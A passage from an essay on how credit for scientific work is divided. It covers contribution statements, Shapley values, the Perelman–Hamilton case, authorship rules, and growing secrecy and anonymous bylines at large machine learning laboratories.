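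Contributors who are not listed as authors are not reliably thanked in the acknowledgements either. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* cites a study of women's studies journals in which women were 93% of the authors but only 66% of the people thanked. The paper also reports that women are a minority of the people financial economists thank, and that women receive fewer acknowledgements than men across many fields.

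### How networks can misdirect credit without prejudice

Rubin and Schneider found, using a model, that credit can be misallocated even without prejudice. The model simulates communities of 100 scientists. Each new scientist forms ties with a few others, tending to choose people who already have many ties. Two scientists then make the same discovery independently. The others learn of it one at a time, and each credits whichever discoverer is fewer ties away. A discoverer wins the prestige when two-thirds of the community credits them.

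People who joined early have more connections, so news of their work travels faster. Rubin and Schneider divided the scientists into two equally skilled groups, one of which had entered the field in large numbers only recently. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the scientist from the established group won about 42% of the time and the scientist from the newer group about 17%. The rest were ties.

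Whether this advantage lasts depends on the size of the newer group. If older scientists retire and the newer group grows to half the community, the advantage soon disappears and then reverses for a while. If the newer group makes up only 10% of the community, and scientists strongly prefer ties with people like themselves, the established group can keep its advantage indefinitely, even after the newer group has its proportional share of posts. In another simulation, scientists also chose research programmes according to how often people like them had recently received credit there, and a community that began with the best division of labour soon moved away from it.

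Nobody in these simulations checks publication dates or protests as Merton's indignant bystanders did, so real communities may correct some of the errors. The model also covers rival discoverers rather than co-authors. But joint papers probably spread in much the same way, since someone who hears of a paper from a friend of one author may well remember it as that author's work.

### Lists of what each author did

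Readers would need to guess less if papers listed who did what. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that medical journals list contributors instead of authors and describe what each one did. Many journals now print a *contribution statement*, a list of what each author did. The most common format is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which grew out of a 2012 workshop at Harvard University and became an American national standard in 2022.

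CRediT has fourteen roles: having the idea, designing the method, writing software, checking results, formal analysis, running experiments, providing materials, looking after data, writing the first draft, revising it, preparing figures, supervising, managing the project and obtaining funding. A person can have several roles and can share any of them with others. Journals may let authors mark a contribution as "lead", "equal" or "supporting".

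A list of each author's roles helps with some of the problems of bylines. A committee can see that the fourth of seven authors wrote all the software, or that the last author only obtained the money. But the roles describe the kind of work, not its amount or quality. If two people are listed under "software", one may have written the whole program and the other may have fixed a single bug. The list also doesn't rank the roles, so a reader still has to decide whether having the idea mattered more than two years of experiments. Journals usually print the list only for authors, so it leaves out technicians who weren't included in the byline.

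The accuracy of contribution statements is doubtful because nobody outside the team can check them. Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues examined contribution forms at a medical journal in 2007. Corresponding authors, who communicate with the journal, often described their own contributions differently when they filled in the same form twice, and their accounts of their co-authors' work often differed from the co-authors' own.

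Honest people also tend to overestimate their own share of joint work, because they remember their own efforts best. When team members each estimate their percentage of the work, the estimates often add up to more than 100%. Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley found in 2016 that the excess grows with the size of the group, probably because each person has more colleagues to overlook. A CRediT statement doesn't include percentages, so it avoids the impossible total, but it doesn't remove the bias.

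Handfield and Zollman warn that compulsory contribution statements could become a box-ticking exercise. Even so, researchers have already used such statements to study how work is divided within teams, which bylines don't show. In 2016 Benoit Macaluso and colleagues analysed statements from tens of thousands of papers and found that women were more likely than men to have performed the experiments, while men were more often credited with most of the other roles.

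### Inferring credit from later citations

Hua-Wei Shen and Albert-László Barabási tried to infer how the scientific community already divides credit, without asking the authors. Their 2014 algorithm finds all the later papers that cite a joint paper and checks what else they cite. If those papers often cite other work by one of the authors, Shen and Barabási take this as a sign that the community sees the joint paper as part of that author's research.

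Suppose Kim and Lee write a paper that ten later papers cite. Six of these also cite an earlier paper that Kim wrote alone, and none cites anything else by Lee. The algorithm gives the joint paper ten points, which it divides equally, and gives Kim six more for the earlier paper. Kim has 11 points and Lee has 5, so they get 69% and 31% of the credit, regardless of the order of their names.

Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel Prizes. In 51 cases (81%), it gave the most credit to the authors who had won the prize. That is impressive for a method that uses only reference lists, but the result shows agreement with the Nobel committee, which might have overlooked somebody. Winning a prize may also lead people to cite the winner's other papers more, which would make the method look better than it is.

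Shen and Barabási set out to measure how scientists perceive a contribution, and that perception can be wrong. If Lee was a student who did most of the work and then left research, their algorithm would still give Kim more than twice as much credit. It would probably also favour Lewontin over Hubby among population geneticists. A committee that used such scores to decide whom to hire would build the Matthew effect into its decisions.

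### Dividing credit by added value

Credit can also be divided according to how much each person added. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953, divides the value of a joint effort this way. To calculate it, one imagines the participants joining one at a time, notes how much value each adds, and averages each person's amounts over all the possible orders. This requires knowing what every possible group of participants could have achieved without the others.

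Suppose D collects data, M invents a method for analysing it and E runs a follow-up experiment. D and M together could have produced a paper worth 60 units, and D and E one worth 30. All three produce a paper worth 100. M and E without D, or any one of the three alone, would have produced nothing.

| Order of joining | Added by D | Added by M | Added by E |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, E | 0 | 60 | 40 |
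| D, E, M | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| M, D, E | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| M, E, D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| E, D, M | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| E, M, D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **48.3** | **33.3** | **18.3** |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. D gets the most because nobody can achieve anything without the data. M gets more than E because the method adds more than the experiment.

People who argue about credit often use a simpler test, which is how much value the project would have lost without them. Without D the project would have been worth nothing, a loss of 100. Without M it would have been worth 30, a loss of 70, and without E it would have been worth 60, a loss of 40. Each figure is correct, but the losses add up to 210, more than twice the value of the paper, so being necessary cannot by itself determine anyone's share. For example, D can truthfully claim that the whole result depended on the data,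 but this does not entitle D to all the credit, since most of the value also depended on M.

If all three contributions are indispensable, so that any smaller group would have produced nothing, the Shapley value gives each person a third of the 100 units, even if D spent three years on the data and E needed only a week for the experiment. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a few simple conditions, such as giving equal shares to people who add equally and nothing to people who add nothing. None of these conditions involves effort, and whether effort should count is a moral question.

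The greater difficulty is finding the value of what each possible group of collaborators would have produced. Three people can form seven different groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. The Higgs paper had 5,154 authors, so the number of possible groups has more than 1,500 digits. In practice, only the group that did the project has work that anyone can examine. The other values are guesses about papers that nobody wrote, and the people best placed to make those guesses also have the most to gain from them.

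It is also unclear what we should assume would happen without a given person. If D had not joined, M and E might have given up, or they might have found someone else to collect the data. Suppose a replacement would have done the job well enough for M and E to produce a paper worth 80. D's absence would then have reduced the value by 20 units, not 100, though D's work would have been exactly the same. A paper's value can also change over time. If E's experiment turns out ten years later to have opened a new field, E's share should rise, but the committees will have made their decisions long before.

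Such values are easier to estimate when a computer can repeat the project without one of its parts. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou estimated Shapley values for the individual examples used to train a machine learning model, by adding examples in many random orders and measuring how much each improved the results. A similar calculation could be done for the NanoGPT speedrun, since anyone can run the code with a change left out. The official table measures gains in order of arrival, so it corresponds to a single row of the calculation for D, M and E. But even a complete set of reruns would measure only the value of the changes to the code, not of the suggestions and failed attempts behind them.

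## What contributors are owed

An estimate of how much each person added to a project doesn't settle whether long or tedious work deserves extra credit, or whether a salary is enough reward. Suppose Rosa, a technician, spends three years measuring the growth rings in 10,000 old timbers. Paul, a climate historian, analyses her measurements for four months and discovers a cycle of droughts that nobody had suspected. The discovery makes him famous. Any patient person could have measured the rings, but if Rosa had been careless, her errors would have hidden the cycle.

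### Five grounds for credit

If credit is divided by effort, Rosa deserves 90% of it, because she worked for 36 of the project's 40 months. But if she had worked half as fast, her share would have risen to 95%, which seems absurd. Dividing credit by difficulty, meaning the time a competent person would need, avoids this problem. Difficulty can also mean how few people could have done the work, and by that standard Paul may deserve more than Rosa.

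They deserve equal credit if judged by *causal contribution*, since neither could have made the discovery without the other, and the Shapley value would give each half. But suppose another technician, Tom, measures 10,000 timbers from a different region as carefully as Rosa did, and they show no cycle. Rosa would then get half the credit for a famous discovery and Tom would get none, although Rosa and Tom did the same work and would deserve equal credit if judged by effort.

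Merton's standard was *value to the community*: he expected esteem to match what a scientist adds to the common fund of knowledge. This standard helps decide how much credit the discovery should bring, but not how Rosa and Paul should divide it. Their shares may also change with time. If twenty other teams use Rosa's measurements to date buildings and study forest fires, her work may eventually prove more valuable than Paul's.

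Rosa and Paul could instead rely on a *prior agreement*. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), advises researchers to decide who will be an author while they plan the work, and to revise the decision as the work changes. This prevents many quarrels. But Rosa may have accepted poor terms because she needed the job, and neither of them could have foreseen a famous discovery. A private agreement also can't make a false byline true, and readers who had no part in the agreement use the byline to learn who did the work.

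The remaining ground is *good incentives for the future*. If careful measurement earns no credit, the next technician may do it carelessly or not at all. Heesen's condition of proportional credit would give the measurements nine times as much credit as the analysis, because they took nine times as long. That would lead a researcher who could do both jobs to publish her measurements immediately instead of keeping them until she had analysed them.

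Science tends to reward social value rather than difficulty, which draws researchers to important questions. If only difficulty counted, a researcher could earn a lot of credit for a difficult measurement that nobody needed. A community therefore has to give up some openness to gain some relevance, unless it chooses which projects to reward by their value and divides each reward among the project's stages by their difficulty.

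Incentives also can't fully determine what people deserve. Giving all the credit to a charming impostor would be unjust to Rosa even if it inspired more young people to become scientists than giving it to her would.

Separating the different parts of credit removes some of the conflict. A statement of who did what is a statement of fact, so it should reflect causal contribution. Pay can reasonably depend on effort and on what was agreed. A hiring committee needs to know what a person can do next, so it should care about skill more than luck and, on that basis, treat Rosa and Tom alike. Prizes are harder, because they are meant both to honour past work and to encourage more of it.

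### How people judge credit

People seem to combine several of these considerations when they assign credit for a scientific discovery. In *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule*, Karabegovic, Blatt and colleagues (2025) gave British participants short stories about priority disputes between scientists. The researchers proposed that credit depends on how competent the discovery makes the scientist look, how grateful people feel, and who had the idea first.

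In one experiment, participants gave a discoverer less credit, and thought he was less competent, if he could have copied the idea from someone else. In another, they felt more grateful to a discoverer who made the discovery public and gave him more credit. This fits the bargain Merton described, in which scientists share their discoveries in return for recognition.

The third experiment showed that people give extra credit for being first. Participants favoured the first discoverer more strongly when they assigned credit than when they judged competence or said how grateful they felt. Karabegovic and colleagues suggest that such intuitions help explain why the priority rule is so popular and has lasted so long. They may be right, but a popular rule can still be unfair. If two people are equally competent and useful, giving more credit to the earlier one needs further justification.

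In *Epistemic gratitude and the provision of information*, by Karabegovic, Wang and colleagues, American participants felt more grateful for information when it brought greater benefits, demanded more of the sender, and was given intentionally and without payment. Rosa's measurements would meet only some of these conditions, because they were useful and demanded a lot of her, but she received a salary for them.

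The order of contributions matters too. *Who owns new creations?* (Heintz, Blazsek and Kominsky) found that people deciding who should own a new object gave more weight to starting it than to completing it. One possible reason is that starting seems more necessary, because without it there is nothing to complete. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found that in a team challenge where players took turns, the last player got less credit or blame if the team's result was already certain before her turn.

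These findings suggest that the public would give generous credit to people who start things. Yet the scientist who finishes a famous problem usually becomes far better known than the one who showed how to approach it. This may be because research is much more complex than objects and team games, and because people who hear about a discovery often learn only who finished it.

### Hamilton, Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

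The Poincaré conjecture, which dates from 1904, concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the conjecture holds that the space is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton found a new way to attack it. He let the space change shape over time according to an equation called the Ricci flow,

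d*g*/d*t* = −2*R*,

where *g* describes distances in the space and *R* is a measure of its curvature. Positively curved regions shrink and negatively curved ones expand, so the flow tends to smooth out irregularities. Hamilton proved that it makes a space perfectly round if *R* is positive everywhere at the start.

Other spaces can develop a thin neck that pinches off, which stops the flow. Hamilton proposed cutting the neck, capping both ends and letting the flow continue. He worked out this procedure for certain four-dimensional spaces and hoped it would work for all three-dimensional ones, but he couldn't prove it.

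The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman supplied the missing steps in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. In *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, he proved a theorem that removed what he called "the major stumbling block in Hamilton's approach". He couldn't confirm what Hamilton had hoped about the curvature's long-run behaviour, so he found a way round it. His introduction credits Hamilton's results one by one and describes his own paper as carrying out "some details of Hamilton program".

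In March 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman its million-dollar Millennium Prize for proving the conjecture, and he refused it that summer. According to CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman*, he told the Interfax news agency that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's. He said his main reason was disagreement with "the organized mathematical community", whose decisions he considered unjust. The Moscow Times' *Perelman Rejects $1M Prize* adds that the institute had ignored Hamilton, but this is true only of the Millennium Prize, since the institute gave him a Clay Research Award in 2003.

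Causal contribution and effort both support Perelman's view that he and Hamilton deserved equal credit, because the proof needed both men's work and Hamilton had worked on the programme for twenty years. The prior agreement is less clear. The institute had offered the prize for a solution, which Perelman had produced, but its rules also allowed it to include the author of earlier work on which a solution crucially depended, so it could have honoured both men without breaking its promise.

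Incentives are another reason to credit Hamilton. Perelman could complete the programme because Hamilton had published each stage, including the problems he couldn't solve. If the founder of a programme gets nothing when a rival completes it, the next founder has a reason to publish less. Lipton used the case in *Who Gets The Credit* (2010) to ask whether researchers should share incomplete ideas. One reader of his blog advised keeping an idea quiet for about a year, because "you need the final results to find a job". Hamilton was already an established professor in 1982 and had less to fear.

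It is hard to decide how far back credit should go. Lipton also describes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Gerhard Frey pointed out in a public lecture that a solution would probably contradict other conjectures. Jean-Pierre Serre made the claim precise, and Ken Ribet proved it. Andrew Wiles began the work that led to a proof of the theorem only after Ribet's proof, and he had some key help from Richard Taylor. If everyone whose work was necessary deserves an equal share, the credit has to be divided among these five, then among the people they relied on, and so on back to Euclid.

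A sensible limit is to credit only earlier researchers who were aiming at the result and left a definite gap for someone else to fill. Hamilton qualifies because he had laid out a route to the conjecture and Perelman filled the gaps in it. Gregorio Ricci doesn't, because he developed the measure of curvature decades before anyone thought of the flow. This test shows who deserves credit, but it doesn't determine whether Hamilton deserved half of the prize or a quarter.

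Perelman's refusal of a million-dollar prize is unusually strong evidence that some scientists care about credit for earlier steps. Merton had relied on bystanders who protested on behalf of others, but they risked little by doing so. But Perelman's motives were mixed. He had already refused other prizes, and his quarrel with mathematicians went beyond their treatment of Hamilton.

### Paid but not named

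Perelman defended Hamilton, who had long been famous among mathematicians, but technicians have seldom had such a defender. *The Invisible Technician*, by the historian Steven Shapin (1989), examines the assistants of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, gives the example of Denis Papin, who designed apparatus for Boyle, performed the experiments and wrote up results that Boyle published as sole author.

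Boyle wasn't a plagiarist by the standards of his time. Papin was in effect his servant, and a gentleman could buy a servant's labour and treat the product as his own. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, people thought servants could make machines work but not produce knowledge. Readers also trusted Boyle's word partly because, as a gentleman of independent means, he had no master to please.

Most people no longer believe that wage-earners can't produce knowledge, but many still think a wage is all they are owed for it. The argument has some force. Paul may have risked his career on a question that might have had no answer, while Rosa received her salary whatever the timbers showed. If she had wanted a share of the credit, she could have asked for it or taken a riskier job.

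But professors receive salaries too, and nobody thinks that their pay cancels their claim to be named as authors. A wage pays for someone's time, but it doesn't give the employer the right to tell readers that he did the work himself. If Papin designed the apparatus and wrote the text, a paper that names only Boyle misinforms its readers, even if Papin was well paid and content.

Shapin also noticed that Boyle's assistants became most visible when an experiment went wrong and Boyle needed to explain the failure. This suggests that, to be fair, Paul should credit Rosa for sound measurements if he would blame her for errors in them.

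### Why authors must answer for the work

Modern rules of authorship tie credit to blame explicitly. ICMJE sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity

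Under these rules, Rosa's position depends on whether her work was "substantial". Acquiring data can satisfy the first condition, but ICMJE also lists "collected data" among the contributions that may earn only an acknowledgement. If her work was substantial, Paul can't keep her off the paper by never showing her a draft, because everyone who meets the first condition should have the chance to meet the others. The committee also asks editors to question papers that use data from poorer countries but have no local authors, and says editors may reject such papers.

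The rules forbid two opposite abuses. A *guest author* is listed in the byline without having earned it, like a lab head who only obtained the funding. A *ghost author* does substantial work but is not listed, like a writer whom a drug company pays to draft a paper that a professor will sign. Guests take credit that belongs to others, and ghosts can escape responsibility. When a paper has both a company's ghost author and a professor as guest author, readers wrongly believe that an independent expert is responsible for it.

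The rules can also exclude people who deserve credit. A statistician who did a crucial analysis but died before the final draft can't approve or answer for it. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes growing concern that the criteria don't suit every discipline and are not always practical. It would help if papers separated credit from responsibility by listing everyone who contributed and saying which of them will answer questions about each part. The requirement that authors take responsibility is also why the ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship.

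The requirement of responsibility is hardest to meet in large teams. The paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had about 5,000 authors. Suppose a paper has only fifty, each a specialist who contributes one part, and each part independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. Each specialist can be 99% confident in their own part, yet the chance that the paper contains at least one serious error is about 40%. Even if everyone has been honest and careful, no one is entitled to feel sure of the whole paper.

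ICMJE expects members of a large group to have "full confidence" in one another's work. Philosophers disagree about what could justify such confidence. Freedman (2015), in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, holds that beliefs based on what other people tell us need evidence. On this view, a physicist who relies on colleagues to calibrate the detector needs some reason to think them reliable, such as knowing how they check their results.

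Other philosophers attribute the knowledge in such teams to the group. In *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, Pritchard accepts that this may sometimes be right, but argues that weaker kinds of dependence on other people explain most of the apparent cases. If he is correct, individuals can usually still answer for what they claim, although they could not have learned it alone.

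A more realistic duty is to know whom to ask. ICMJE already says authors should be able to identify which colleagues are responsible for which parts. The team can then be collectively responsible for having good internal checks, and each member for their own part. But this works only if members can inspect the evidence when they have doubts. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) lists authors' access to clinical trial data among the subjects the committee revised in 2026.

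### Whether secret research is science

Colleagues can check a claim only if its author shares it. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, go further and argue that sharing is what makes research scientific. They want to explain what separates academic science from the research companies do for profit. For example, a drug company may hide a trial that went badly, and a tobacco company may publish only studies that cast doubt on the harm of smoking.

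They begin by rejecting the idea that research is scientific if it succeeds in producing knowledge. That would exclude failed experiments and mistaken theories, which scientists often produce and which are still science. It would also include looking round a room and correctly reporting the colour of the chairs, which produces knowledge, but hardly scientific knowledge.

Bright and Heesen therefore look for a social rule that scientists in all fields share and that doesn't itself guarantee truth, and they settle on Merton's norm of communism. Science is a joint activity, and people who don't let others examine and use their work aren't taking part in it. This excludes alchemists who kept their recipes secret, and also cranks, who publish eagerly but don't accept that anyone else may judge their work. History and philosophy count as science if their practitioners share their work. The standard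 is a matter of degree, so a claim becomes more scientific as its author makes it more available.

One objection to calling secret research unscientific is that it can be excellent. It seems odd to deny that Cavendish was doing science when he carefully measured something and put the result in a drawer. Bright and Heesen can reply that by "unscientific" they do not mean "wrong". Cavendish had found something out, but he had not yet contributed it to science. This reply is consistent, but it makes their claim less surprising, because most people use "scientific" for careful methods as well as for membership of a community.

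A related worry is that they chose their definition partly because it condemns commercial research, as they openly admit. They also say they have no "knockdown argument" that it is the uniquely correct one. Readers who don't already distrust companies therefore have less reason to accept it. The evidence that companies hide inconvenient results is an argument against hiding them, whatever we call the research.

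Forcing companies to share might also lead them to do less research, since they pay for it in the hope of profit. Bright and Heesen answer that the state could nationalise both the research and the companies. But public ownership doesn't guarantee openness. The American government ran the project that built the first atomic bomb and kept it highly secret.

The definition also gives little guidance on timing. A mathematician may keep a lemma to herself for a year while she tries to prove the theorem, and then share everything. Nobody else can use the lemma during that year, but she hasn't refused to let others judge it. A month's delay to check the proof seems reasonable and a ten-year delay to keep rivals away does not, but the definition alone doesn't establish how long is too long.

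A duty to share does not establish what other people owe in return. If Rosa must release her measurements as soon as she finishes them, Paul can use them to become famous without meeting her. The more strictly a community requires sharing, the more it owes to people whose work becomes useful to everyone.

### Citing, sharing and not overclaiming

Researchers can treat one another badly in three easily confused ways: by not saying whose work they used, by not sharing their own, or by claiming to have done more than they did.

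The duty to *cite* is owed mainly to earlier contributors, though readers also benefit from knowing where an idea came from. It applies even when the law allows copying. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) note that people condemn plagiarism that breaks no law, that researchers have found this attitude in several cultures, and that it appears early in childhood. Someone who forgets where an argument came from still owes its author a correction, because the duty doesn't depend on bad intentions.

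The duty to *share* is owed to the community, including people who will never be cited. It has more exceptions. A researcher may need to check a result first, protect a patient's privacy, or keep a dangerous method from people who might misuse it. Someone who has promised to keep a colleague's unpublished idea confidential may even have a duty not to share it.

The duty not to overclaim is owed to readers, who may be misled, and to everyone whose share of the credit would shrink. Citations alone don't satisfy it. Merton cited Zuckerman repeatedly in his paper on the Matthew effect but, as he later admitted, still took too much of the credit.

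A paper's title can claim credit or give it. In June 2006 the mathematicians Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a long account that filled in the details of Hamilton and Perelman's work on the Poincaré conjecture, under a title that began "A Complete Proof". That December they released a revised version as *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*. The mathematics was largely the same, but the new title attributed the proof to Hamilton and Perelman. The revised version credits Hamilton with the fundamental ideas and Perelman with "fresh new ideas" that overcame the main obstacles.

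Someone can fulfil any of these duties while neglecting the others. Cavendish claimed and shared too little. Boyle shared Papin's results but claimed them as his own. A company can publish a paper with perfect citations and modest conclusions while withholding the data needed to check it. Perelman did well on all three. He posted his proof publicly, named the results he had used, and described his solution of a century-old problem as filling in some details.

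## Credit and secrecy inside large machine learning laboratories

Perelman could post his proof online because nobody else owned it. A researcher at a machine learning company usually signs a contract that gives her employer whatever she discovers at work, and the employer decides whether to publish it. If the company keeps her result secret, she loses the public recognition that Merton considered a scientist's only property in a finding.

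Apart from any authorship credit, a researcher at a large laboratory receives a salary and often shares, and good work can bring her promotion, the respect of colleagues and more computing time for her experiments. Her managers can read her code and experiment logs, so they may notice work that a byline would not show. If she finds a change that cuts the cost of training by 1%, a company that spends $500 million a year on training would save $5 million, though a conference reviewer might call the change incremental.

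Managers can also weaken the incentive to hide intermediate results. In Heesen's model, scientists share each stage of a project if the earlier stages earn enough credit relative to their difficulty, and a manager who sees every stage can assign credit accordingly. But only a few people give out this internal credit. If they misjudge a researcher's work, she has no wider community to appeal to, and other employers may never hear what she did.

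### What it costs a firm to let scientists publish

Many companies let their scientists publish, partly because scientists will accept lower pay in return. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, distinguished two ways in which openness might affect wages. Researchers who enjoy taking part in science may settle for less money, but a firm that takes part in open science may also learn of useful discoveries sooner, become more productive and share some of the gains with its staff. Because the ablest researchers get better offers everywhere, which can distort simple comparisons between firms, Stern compared the offers that different employers had made to the same young biologists. He found that jobs with more scientific freedom generally paid less.

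Suppose a biologist is indifferent between a job at $100,000 that allows her to publish and a similar one at $115,000 that doesn't. Publishing is worth $15,000 a year to her, so a firm that allows it saves that much on her salary. The firm benefits overall only if her papers cost it less than that in lost advantage over its competitors.

Open science is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. This may seem surprising, because firms with weak patents have less to protect and can still save on wages by letting scientists publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) offers an explanation, using a model in which firms and scientists bargain over whether to keep a result secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. If a biologist's paper would cost her employer $50,000 in lost sales, and letting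 her publish saves less than that in wages, the employer should forbid it. If a patent prevents four-fifths of the loss, the paper costs only $10,000, and the employer should let her publish if the wage savings are larger.

Google's researchers published the design of the Transformer in 2017, and the company also patented it. There is no public sign that Google has sued anyone over the patent, and its competitors built their products on the design. Patents probably protect training methods poorly, because a company can use a rival's method on its own computers without outsiders noticing. The methods can also be worth millions of dollars, far more than most researchers would give up in pay to publish them.

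Scientists differ greatly in how much extra pay they would want in return for not publishing. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly for their help in getting jobs asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more than their peers.

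Money is therefore a good substitute for credit if a researcher wanted credit mainly to advance her career, and a worse one if she believes in Merton's norm of communism. A secretive firm may end up with staff who care less about sharing even if nobody changes their mind after joining. But the survey covered biologists answering hypothetical questions, and the sums offered in machine learning can be much larger.

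### What laboratory bylines reveal

Suppose an engineer called Mei spends six weeks removing duplicate web pages from a model's training text, and the model improves slightly. How much outsiders learn about her work depends largely on how her employer lists contributors.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, had eight authors. In a footnote, they wrote that they had contributed equally and that the order of their names was random, and they described what each had done. For example, Jakob Uszkoreit had proposed replacing the older recurrent networks with self-attention, and Niki Parmar had "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". A footnote like this could record Mei's six weeks. But it leaves unclear who did most, because it calls the contributions equal and also describes Ashish Vaswani as "crucially involved in every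 aspect of this work". Vaswani's name happened to come first in the random order, so researchers cite the paper as "Vaswani et al."

OpenAI published its 2023 report on GPT-4 under the company's name and asked readers to cite it that way. The report also listed more than 200 people by area, such as pretraining, vision and deployment, and named leaders for jobs as specific as hardware correctness. It credited one group with "training run babysitting", or monitoring the model while it trained. Names within each group were in alphabetical order. Mei would probably appear under data, so a future employer could see what kind of work she had done but not how much she had done or whether it helped.

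Google's lists are longer and give less detail about each person. In the first Gemini report, from December 2023, Google divided people into ranks such as lead, core contributor and contributor, and listed the names within each rank in random order. Mei would have been a contributor, the rank for people who were only partly involved. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had 3,295 authors. The first-name initials of the first 43 spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". Researchers cite the report as "Comanici et al.", and Gheorghe Comanici seems to be listed first at least partly because his first name begins with G.

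The Chinese company DeepSeek is unusual in naming people with low-status jobs. Its December 2024 report on its V3 model lists staff under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. Papers rarely name the people who label data, although models depend on their work. DeepSeek also credits people who have left, marking their names with an asterisk. Its report on the R1 model, a month later, separates core contributors from the rest. Either report would list Mei's name without describing what she did.

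Companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks and the safety tests staff ran on it. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 has no list of authors, so outsiders would learn nothing about Mei from it. By late 2026, the leading companies were announcing even major discoveries anonymously. In a joint statement with OpenAI that December about weaknesses in widely used encryption, Anthropic (2026) credited the findings only to "researchers" at the two companies.

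A detailed list of roles helps employees find their next job, but competitors can also use it to decide whom to hire, so companies have a commercial reason to keep contributors anonymous. None of these formats shows how much a small contribution improved the model. Mei's managers could find out by training a small model with and without the duplicate pages, but if the company keeps the result secret, she may have no evidence to show anyone else.

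### The retreat from open publication

OpenAI's founders expected to become more secretive. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that the laboratory should share less as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk. The email shows OpenAI deliberately using openness to attract staff, the trade that Stern described.

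In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave another reason for future secrecy when it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In the GPT-4 report, it cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and training methods, but outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

The evidence about Google DeepMind is less direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on the laboratory's policies, based on interviews with current and former researchers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points. The laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer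 papers now. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These accounts come from unnamed people, who may have been unhappy with the policy, and they don't show how many papers it stopped. If they are accurate, the selective publication they describe is worse for science than the delay. Suppose a laboratory compares its model with a rival's on ten tasks, does better on five, and publishes only those five results. Every figure it publishes is true, but readers will think its model did better on every task tested.

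The companies' own publications are firmer evidence of the retreat. Researchers at Stanford (2025) score companies on how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late, which delayed public credit for the report's 3,295 authors. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports that the overall score fell from 58 to 40, and that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their largest systems.

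Other companies have instead released *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI describes these models as more competitive than ever. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his company's openness in terms close to Merton's. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when other people build on their work, and that giving something away brings extra honour. OpenAI also released open-weight models in August 2025.

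But releasing the weights shares the finished product more than the research behind it. Without the data and the training code, other scientists can use a model but can't repeat its training or find out which small steps improved it. This helps explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release open-weight models, scored in the bottom half of Stanford's ranking.

Contracts can also stop employees from speaking for themselves. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over terms that restrict what they may say in public. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the disputed clauses impose a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. Google replied that it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want the old contracts changed too. The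 protest was not about authorship, but Merton relied on indignant colleagues to speak up when someone took credit unfairly, and people who fear breaking a contract are less likely to do that.

### Pay, computing time and moves between firms

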